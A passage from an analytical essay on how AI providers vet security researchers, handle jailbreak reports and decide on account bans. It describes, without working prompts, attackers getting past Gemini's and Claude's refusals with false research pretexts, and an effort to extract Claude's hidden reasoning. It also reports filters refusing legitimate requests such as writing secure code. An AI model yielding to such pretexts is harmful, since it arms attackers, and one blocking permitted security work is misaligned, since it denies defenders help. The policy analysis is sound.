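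The difference between the tiers is large. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the standard safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made little difference because the model's training still led it to refuse. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult requests, so Blue may help much more with routine defence.

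OpenAI said in June that approval is not automatic. It considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion probably favours well-known companies over hobbyists. Since September, individual customers have also needed hardware security keys, small devices that prove who is logging in.

Organisations must accept stricter terms than ordinary customers, and a university's lawyers might well hesitate to agree to them. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and treats false information in the application as a serious breach of contract. If someone uses the approved credentials in breach of the terms and harms a third party, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limits on liability.

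OpenAI has a separate programme for biology, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is open only to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Their researchers get more detailed answers on subjects with both peaceful and dangerous uses, but OpenAI still monitors for abuse and blocks help with weapons.

### Does verification permit jailbreak research?

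None of these schemes authorises attacks on the provider's own safeguards. Anthropic still bans verified customers from jailbreaking without prior authorisation, which its Cyber Verification Program doesn't provide. OpenAI lets customers test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, so attacking ChatGPT's safeguards would require OpenAI's permission. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, reminded trusted users that they must still follow the usage policies, which now forbid circumventing safeguards.

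The term "red teaming" makes this easy to misunderstand. A customer with Red Team Access may use Claude to attack a bank's network with the bank's consent, but may not attack Claude itself.

| Programme | What it lets people do | Does it permit attacks on the provider's safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security work on authorised systems | No |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red | Security work on authorised systems | No |
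| OpenAI's life-science programme | Research with fewer restrictions on biology | No |
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | Testing through separate accounts | Yes, for universal biological jailbreaks |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Testing by accepted applicants | Yes, for universal biological jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 cyber programme | Submitting cyber jailbreaks | Apparently, since Anthropic invites the results |

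In *Early access for safety testing*, published at the end of 2024, OpenAI also invited outside safety researchers to apply for access to its next models before release and to help develop new evaluations. That is closer to jailbreak research than Daybreak is, but a researcher would still need to ask what the invitation covered.

Even permission to jailbreak a model with looser safeguards would be of limited use to jailbreak researchers, because they would not be testing the system the public uses. They need access to the normal safeguards and an exemption from the rule against attacking them, whereas security professionals need looser safeguards and can work under the existing rules.

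Providers could use their existing identity checks to offer that exemption. The invented provider from earlier has 1,000 attackers and 200 good-faith researchers, and its system flags and bans 90% of both groups. It might verify 150 of the researchers and exempt them from bans, but also verify ten attackers by mistake. It would then ban 45 researchers instead of 180, and the number of attackers who escape a ban would rise from 100 to 109. The ten verified attackers would have more time to look for a jailbreak, but the model would still have its normal safeguards. If verification also switched off those safeguards, the ten attackers could do far more harm.

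### Why providers want to vet people

The providers' case for verified access rests on how capable the models have become. OpenAI says GPT-6 found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox and developed exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). The software's owners have patched them, but a criminal with the same model could have exploited them. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised version of the model, to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers, with extra identity checks and monitoring.

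An attacker and a defender may send identical requests, so it helps the provider to know that an account belongs to, say, a hospital's security team. OpenAI argues in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should reach defenders broadly but "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The Chinese developer Z.ai similarly gives only selected security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

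Vetting also gives a provider someone to hold responsible. A verified customer who misuses a model loses more than a free account and can't easily return under another name. But vetting won't stop a determined insider or someone who steals an employee's credentials, so the providers also monitor verified accounts.

### What security researchers complained about in 2026

Many complaints came from people whose legitimate work the safeguards had blocked. Graham Helton, a professional red teamer, ran into Claude's new restrictions in April and described the experience in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026). He thinks AI agents greatly speed up a red team's work, so a block is more than a minor inconvenience for him.

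In June the security veteran Matt Suiche complained to TechCrunch that asking Fable 5 to write secure code was enough to move a user to a weaker model. He thought the filter reacted to any cybersecurity vocabulary, according to Powered by AI's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*. His explanation is an outsider's guess, but blocking requests for secure code clearly works against the safeguard's purpose. A July TechCrunch article, summarised in OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, said that vetted programmes and strict guardrails hindered both network defenders and researchers who study attacks. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates from the leading models.

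Passing an identity check doesn't always get a researcher access. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher wrote that he had passed the company's identity check but kept getting a message that his identity couldn't be verified or his account was ineligible. He said that Anthropic had approved him instantly, and that OpenAI's support staff told him they couldn't escalate the problem. He worked for a large company but wanted access for his own research, so his employer's reputation may not have counted.

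Five researchers who already had trusted access lost it in August. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, which summarises what they told TechCrunch, says OpenAI blamed a technical error and asked them to verify their identity again. This was probably a mistake rather than a crackdown, but it interrupted their work and showed that verified status doesn't protect researchers when the provider's software fails to recognise it.

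Other researchers worry about what the provider learns. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* points out that monitoring shows OpenAI which systems its customers are probing and which flaws they have found. Anyone who broke into those logs would get a guide to unpatched vulnerabilities at many organisations. In late October, OpenAI told some Daybreak Blue customers that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Customers objected that OpenAI might train competing products on their work. OpenAI safety lead Fouad Matin then told CyberScoop that customers could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse, Johnson reported.

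### Who gets left out?

Providers decide who may use these programmes, so they can choose their own critics. Although Matin said "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity when OpenAI expanded trusted access in April, the company planned to give its more permissive model first to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

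This matters less for Daybreak, whose customers mostly study other companies' systems, than for the bounties, whose participants study the provider's own. Anthropic started its May 2025 bounty, which offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an unreleased system, with people from its previous programme. Inviting experienced testers makes sense, and there is no evidence that Anthropic rejects applicants for criticising it, but outsiders can't check because the company doesn't publish whom it turns down or why.

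Independent researchers can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access as individuals. Anthropic aims to answer them within two days, and those it rejects can apply again after seven. Individuals can't apply for the higher tiers, however, and the ID check would be an obstacle for pseudonymous testers such as Pliny the Liberator. Stanford HAI found that slow approval elsewhere forced researchers to wait for unresponsive access programmes or risk losing their accounts by testing without permission.

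### FLARE-AI: one report to many companies

Verification comes too late for people who already have a jailbreak to report, and they may need to tell several companies about it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws to examine how well they serve these people. The systems included those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, public databases of AI incidents, and security coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC).

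They found five recurring problems. Researchers often didn't know the channels existed and couldn't easily tell which flaws each one covered. The forms asked for different information, from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on one run by MITRE, an American research organisation. Organisations rarely passed reports on to others. Only one of the 12 gave guidance on reporting child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even for someone who wants to report it.

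Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, while nine allowed public disclosure. Eight coordinated with other organisations, which is surprising because recipients rarely share reports. Some of the eight may coordinate less than their policies describe.

Between June and August 2025, the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including two people each from OpenAI and Anthropic and one each from Google and Meta. Security researchers tested early versions of the tool by reporting real flaws they had found. They wanted a short form, but recipients wanted enough detail to act on the reports. Developers said, for example, that they need to know the model's version and whether someone reached it through a website, an API or another company's product. Most existing forms collect only the model's name.

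FLARE-AI tries to satisfy both groups with a form that starts with a few questions and selects the rest based on the answers. The form has 17 to 30 fields, only six of which are compulsory. It produces a standard report that software can read, and the user can send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. A user who doesn't trust this process can download the report and send it privately, without FLARE-AI storing a copy.

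Nobody appears to have published data on how many people have used the tool since its release in July 2026, how often companies reply, or whether any report has led to a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described it in August as an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to engage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop it, which is encouraging, but that doesn't commit them to answering reports sent through it. xAI didn't answer Barton-Cooper's report, even though he sent it to the right address.

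### What CERT/CC achieved with two jailbreaks

CERT/CC has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988, and FLARE-AI can send reports to it. CERT/CC's handling of the two jailbreaks of 2025 is the best public test of how this works for AI. It published its note roughly seven weeks after notifying most of the companies. David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle, who had reported the jailbreaks, did not have to negotiate with seven companies.

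The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) received a statement only from DeepSeek, and its note lists the status of the other six companies as "Unknown" for both jailbreaks. The note names DeepSeek's service among those affected by the first jailbreak but marks the company "Not Affected" by it. It also lists Microsoft's Copilot as an affected service, but Microsoft is not on the list of companies that CERT/CC notified.

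A reader therefore can't tell from the note which services were still vulnerable when it came out, although it described both techniques in general terms. CERT/CC judged the jailbreaks to be "of low severity on their own", so the risk was probably acceptable. Publishing on the same schedule would be much harder to justify if the technique produced reliable instructions for a nerve agent and six companies hadn't confirmed a fix.

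CERT/CC can contact companies and publish a note, but it can't make them reply. When a company that makes ordinary software doesn't reply, outsiders can often install the new version and see whether the flaw is gone. Jailbreak researchers can check for a fix only by running the forbidden prompts again, on an account they might lose.

### The proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a specialised organisation to do this work. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, at any time of year, and the clearinghouse would:

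- check the researcher's identity and set limited confidentiality terms;
- grade the jailbreak on a common scale, with outside specialists confirming that the answers are dangerous;
- notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a repair;
- help the researcher publish afterwards, with credit and a bounty from the participating developers.

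It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how severe they were and how long repairs took.

Common grading would stop developers from judging reports about their own models, and a shared embargo would prevent any one company from delaying publication indefinitely. Counts of reported jailbreaks could be misleading, because a popular model with a generous bounty would attract more testers and so collect more reports than a worse model that nobody tested. Repair times would be a fairer comparison because they depend less on the number of testers.

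Until such an organisation exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that each developer let an independent expert hear appeals against its severity ratings. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often it did so. They also want Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make more use of an existing agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum. That could get warnings to rival companies quickly, but the public would learn little unless the Forum reported how often its members used the agreement.

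### Who would pay, and who would hold the dangerous details?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that participating developers would fund the bounties, but not who would pay for the staff. If developers paid for each serious jailbreak, they would have a reason to press for lower grades. A fixed annual contribution would weaken that incentive, though developers could still threaten to leave. Public funding would avoid dependence on developers but create dependence on government. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sponsors CERT/CC's notes, and the government is setting up its own vulnerability clearinghouse. In June, Axios reported doubts about whether the clearinghouse would have enough staff. After the dispute over Fable 5, some developers may also hesitate to let a government see their failures first.

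A clearinghouse would need to hold working prompts and some of the harmful answers, since its specialists couldn't otherwise judge whether the answers were accurate. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that it host shared datasets for training classifiers. A thief could steal jailbreaks for every leading model, including ones that nobody had fixed yet. The clearinghouse could reduce this danger by deleting answers after grading them and storing prompts separately from the names of the models they worked on, but it would still be a more attractive target than any single company's inbox.

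### Could a coordinator protect an account?

A coordinator can't stop OpenAI or Anthropic from closing a researcher's account, because it isn't a party to the researcher's contract with the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposals don't include a promise not to ban people who report jailbreaks.

CERT/CC allows anonymous reporting, which offers some protection. But a useful report contains the exact prompts, and a company that keeps conversation logs could search for those prompts to find the account that sent them. The proposed clearinghouse would know who its researchers were, so it would have to withhold their names from developers to offer even this limited protection.

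Developers could solve the problem themselves by agreeing, as a condition of joining the clearinghouse, not to ban people for tests they reported through it. The clearinghouse could then confirm when it received a report and which tests the report covered. Anyone banned by mistake would have independent evidence for an appeal, which none of the researchers in the known cases seems to have had.

This would still not protect researchers before they report a bypass, because the provider's software can close their accounts while they are testing. To help at that stage, a coordinator would have to register researchers and their plans before they started, much as universities would under the 2024 safe harbor proposal. The provider's enforcement system would also have to check that register before banning anyone.

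## When is an account ban justified?

A permanent ban is easy to justify against someone who uses a jailbreak to harm people or sells it to others who will, but much harder to justify against someone who has only found one. Many accounts fall between these cases, and the provider has to decide with incomplete information whether to block a request, restrict or suspend the account, or close it permanently.

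### The case for bans

Providers can't reliably read a person's intent from a prompt. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker linked to China who asked Google's Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system. Gemini declined, but gave useful help after the attacker claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag hacking contest. Google noted that the same questions from a real contestant would have been harmless.

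Other attackers have told similar stories. A group backed by the Iranian government posed as a student finishing a university project. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes another group that posed as a security expert auditing routers. In the most serious case, described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored them. They used Claude against about thirty organisations and broke into a few. If claiming to do research were enough to keep an account, all these groups could have kept theirs.

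Reporting real flaws doesn't prove good faith either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. This person claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also hacked and extorted.

Attackers often develop their techniques by trial and error, so a provider may want to ban someone who keeps trying, even if nothing has worked yet. In the same report, Anthropic says that an AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to see which would make it reveal its hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign to copy Claude's abilities.

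A provider can restore an account it closed by mistake, but it can't take back weapon instructions once someone has saved them. Waiting for a review also gives an attacker time to do harm. In one ShinyHunters intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

Exempting some accounts from bans would also make those accounts worth stealing. Anthropic points out that stolen API keys hide attackers, because the activity appears to come from the rightful owner. One activist hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys. A thief with an exempt researcher's key could attack the safeguards for weeks while appearing to do approved research.

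### Microsoft's action against Storm-2139

Some people who bypass safeguards are running a business. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network, Storm-2139, whose members collected customers' exposed login details from public sources and used them to enter accounts with AI services. They altered what the services could do and resold access, along with instructions for making harmful images, including fake sexual images of celebrities.

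Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and the court let the company seize a website the network relied on. The case became public in January, according to Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025). In February, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement. Account bans alone would have achieved little, because the accounts belonged to customers whose credentials the network had stolen.

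Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* invokes the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1201 of the copyright law, and federal trademark law against people who bypassed AI safeguards. The first two laws also worry jailbreak researchers. But the defendants allegedly used stolen credentials and sold access, so the case is weak evidence of how a court would treat a researcher who jailbreaks a model through their own account.

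Microsoft says the lawsuit disrupted the network and deterred its members. It cites emails in which suspected members blamed one another, and online posts revealing personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. The lawsuit clearly alarmed the suspected members, but it didn't end the trade. Eighteen months later, Kriminal was selling criminals access to what appeared to be a jailbroken Grok.

### The case against bans

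Bans do the most damage to people who obey them, because careful researchers are less willing than criminals to come back under another name.

Banning a tester also leaves the flaw in place. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that without widespread testing, foreign adversaries would still find the flaws but the public wouldn't know about them. They go too far when they add that safety testing creates no additional risk. A tester who gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent now has the explanation, and someone could steal it. But they are right that a provider loses a source of warnings when it drives testers away.

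The provider is also judging its own critics, as Midjourney did when it banned Reid Southen. Longpre and colleagues want companies to promise not to limit research on the grounds that "it may be against the interests of our company". Such a promise would be hard to enforce, because a jailbreak tester has nearly always broken some rule that the company can cite instead.

A ban also blocks far more than the risky use, because someone can lose the account they use for all their other work over one dangerous answer about biology. The provider could often deal with the danger by switching off only answers about biology.

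### How often do banned users return?

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to publish how often banned users return, but the companies describe determined users coming back quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

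OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI disrupted it in October 2024. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a China-linked group trying to use a script that automatically opens and cancels premium AI accounts, which makes each ban easier to recover from.

Companies select these cases for being notable, so the cases probably overstate how often an ordinary rule-breaker returns. Wikipedia provides better data. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) studied 8,551 cases in which a banned user opened a new account and Wikipedia banned that one too. Before their first ban, these users had been active for a median of 18 days, compared with four hours for banned users who weren't known to have returned.

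The study doesn't give an overall return rate, and it leaves out people who came back and behaved well. Niverthi and colleagues cite Reddit's figure that moderators identify only 10% of people who evade bans, so many returns must go unnoticed. AI companies can check phone numbers and payment cards, which should help them catch more. Even so, a ban probably gets rid of casual vandals more reliably than people with a serious project.

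A ban that only briefly delays attackers may still be worthwhile. Suppose the hypothetical provider described earlier bans 900 attackers and 180 good-faith researchers, leaving aside the ordinary users it bans by mistake. If every attacker returns after five days and every researcher stays away for a year, the bans prevent 4,500 days of attacks and 65,700 days of research. They are worthwhile only if a day of an attacker's access does more than about 15 times as much harm as a day of a researcher's access does good. That is easy to believe if the attackers are breaking into hospital systems, but not if they are generating rude jokes.

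If the provider instead suspends all 1,080 accounts and clears every researcher within two weeks, the attackers are still away for five days, but the provider loses no more than 2,520 days of research. This advantage depends on reviewers being able to tell researchers from attackers. If they can't, the suspensions become bans and the advantage disappears.

### Which response does each argument support?

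| Response | What it prevents | Cost to a good-faith tester |
|---|---|---|
| Block the request | One dangerous answer | One failed test |
| Limit a feature or subject | More attempts in the same area | Research in that area |
| Suspend during a review | All use of the account for a few days | A delay, if someone reviews the case promptly |
| Ban permanently | All use until the person opens another account | Everything on the account |

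Uncertainty about a user's intent is mainly a reason to block requests, because the provider can refuse dangerous help to everyone without working out who is lying. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher in an unsupported region exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic says its classifiers confined the work to its weakest models, and it estimates that Claude's help was mostly clerical.

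Blocking works less well when a subject is useful for both medicine and weapons. In two other cases, researchers studied venoms and toxins mostly without being blocked, because Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices from making known biological weapons. The company concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users. This supports checking people before giving them access, which doesn't require banning more of them afterwards.

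Because some users falsely claim to be researchers, a provider has reason to ask for evidence. It can suspend a suspicious account until the user supplies some, such as a contract with the company whose systems they say they are testing.

Repeated probing is a better reason to act against the whole account, because every blocked request gives the tester information for the next attempt. But a cap on attempts or a temporary suspension also interrupts this learning. The risk of irreversible harm justifies a quick response, but a provider can suspend an account in seconds and take a week to decide whether to close it. The suspension stops the output, so a permanent ban adds protection only if the person is likely to misuse the account again.

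The risk of abuse is a reason to keep exemptions narrow, for example by limiting them to one model and a few months, and to watch for signs that someone has stolen the account.

The arguments against bans don't rule them out in every case. A provider doesn't have to let an attacker stay just because they could come back. If a company can't be trusted to judge its critics, an outside reviewer should hear their appeals, but should still uphold a ban on a thief. The loss of unrelated work is a good reason to let banned users export their data, and to use a narrower restriction where one would be enough.

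Even against real attackers, an immediate ban isn't always the best response. The Iranian group that posed as a student gave Gemini a script containing its server's address and encryption key, which helped Google Threat Intelligence Group disrupt its campaign. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days investigating and banned accounts as it identified them. But while a provider watches attackers, they may reach more victims.

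### The finding and the conduct around it

Banning someone solely for discovering that a safeguard fails is hard to defend when Anthropic and OpenAI pay accepted testers for the same discovery. An outsider's lack of permission matters, but the provider can tell them to stop and direct them to a bounty or reporting form. If they carry on, the provider has better grounds for a sanction.

Selling access, using stolen credentials, attacking real systems and extorting companies are much more serious because they harm people whether or not the jailbreak is new. The ShinyHunters affiliate's bounty reports don't excuse the extortion, although the companies should still fix the flaws.

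A provider can enforce rules about conduct without proving what someone intended. Anthropic did this with the scientists whose bans it announced in September 2026 in connection with possible bioweapon research. It doesn't assert that they meant harm, but they had evaded its regional restrictions, in some cases through resellers or disguised servers, and some had obscured the purpose of their work.

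A company that wants to get rid of a critic can look for a rule the person broke and use it as a pretext for a ban. For instance, opening a second account after a mistaken ban breaks the rules but doesn't make the person dangerous. A permanent ban should require conduct that is harmful in itself or a refusal to stop after a fair warning, and the provider should tell the user which of these was the reason.

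### What should the provider weigh?

Using a jailbreak to harm others is the most important consideration and can justify a ban on its own. How the work develops over time may also indicate its purpose. OpenAI banned a Russian-speaking malware developer who kept returning to the same code, a pattern it considered "consistent with ongoing development rather than occasional testing". Someone testing a jailbreak may ask the same question fifty times to measure how often it works, but doesn't need to ask for the next step in building a weapon.

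The number of violations is a poor measure of danger, because fifty versions of a mildly harmful answer matter less than one complete set of instructions for a nerve agent. A careful tester stops once they have enough evidence and stores it securely. Longpre and colleagues' draft rules tell researchers who come across someone else's private data to stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy. A similar rule would suit weapons instructions, as long as the provider first gets what it needs to reproduce the flaw. The provider can't inspect a tester's computer, so it has to ask how the tester stored the model's answers and judge whether the reply is credible.

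Promptly reporting a working jailbreak is more convincing than claiming good intentions, because the report helps the provider block the jailbreak. An attacker could report one technique and keep a better one, but would probably still lose the one they reported. Good faith is easier to fake by telling the provider about a test in advance, since anyone can email a research plan. Prior notice should therefore get the account a human review before any ban, but it should not rule out a ban.

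Publishing a jailbreak can do more damage than anything the tester does personally, depending on what the method unlocks and whether it still works. A ban is justified for publishing prompts that still produce instructions for a chemical weapon, but not for announcing that a jailbreak exists or publishing a trick that makes a chatbot swear.

A person who continues after a clear warning has shown that a warning isn't enough, but only if the warning was accurate. Particular phrases seem to have triggered OpenAI's 2024 warnings about o1, so continuing to type "reasoning trace" didn't show that a user was dangerous.

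### Four invented accounts

| | Student | Biosecurity tester | Publisher | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output obtained | Rude jokes about a politician | Three detailed answers about making a virus more dangerous | Complete instructions for a nerve agent | Code for breaking into a named company |
| Harm to others | None | None | Likely if someone uses the method | Under way |
| Storage | Screenshots in a group chat | Encrypted on one computer | Posted online | Unknown |
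| Report to the provider | None | The same day | None | None |
| Working method published | Yes, but harmless | No | Yes | No |
| Prior notice | None | Emailed a plan a week earlier | None | Says a client gave permission |
| Response to warnings | Has received none | Has received none | Ignored one | Ignored two |
| Suitable response | Block the jokes | Suspend briefly, then restore | Ban | Suspend at once, then ban |

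The provider could reasonably ignore the student. If the student keeps going, a warning is enough, and a ban would mostly lead them to open a second account.

The biosecurity tester obtained far more dangerous material. The provider's software can't detect that a report is coming, so an immediate suspension is reasonable even though the tester sent a plan. The report should quickly reach someone who can lift the suspension. The provider could keep biology requests blocked on the account until it fixes the flaw, and ask the tester to delete the answers once its engineers have reproduced them. Although the tester broke the rule against unauthorised testing, a permanent ban would remove someone who behaved carefully, and colleagues who heard about it might not report their own findings.

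Banning someone who publishes a working jailbreak is justified, even if they sincerely believe that publicity forces companies to fix flaws, because readers can use the method to cause harm. The ban is the least urgent part of the response, though. Others can still use the method after the ban, so the provider first has to block it and warn other companies whose models may be vulnerable.

The attacker says a company has hired them to test its security. This is ordinary work, and a real professional might describe it in the same words. The provider should suspend the account, ask for the contract and a contact at the company, then check with the company independently. If the company has never heard of the tester, the provider should close the account, look for others linked to it and help the company. If the account instead belongs to a dentist whose API key someone stole, the provider should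 cancel the key and let the dentist keep the account.

### Where people would still disagree

People who fear a catastrophe will accept more mistaken suspensions and bans. If one in 10,000 accounts that a provider flags for dangerous biology belonged to someone planning mass murder, many people would accept unnecessarily suspending the other 9,999 to interrupt that plan. Fewer would accept permanently banning them all, but someone who doubts that reviewers could identify the would-be murderer might.

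People also disagree about what providers owe their customers. Some say a private company may choose whom it serves, and that testers who agreed to the rules have little to complain about. Others say that when hundreds of millions of people use a product, closing a tester's account affects everyone who relies on independent checks of its safety. A provider could accept the second view and still require testers to identify themselves, which would exclude pseudonymous testers such as Pliny the Liberator.

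The publisher's case is much harder to judge if they had reported the nerve-agent method six months earlier and received only an automated reply. In ordinary computer security, many people would say that the company had lost its right to secrecy after 90 days. Others would object that strangers shouldn't face a chemical attack because a company ignored a report. Describing the flaw without posting the prompts would be safer, but the company could then deny that the jailbreak had ever worked.
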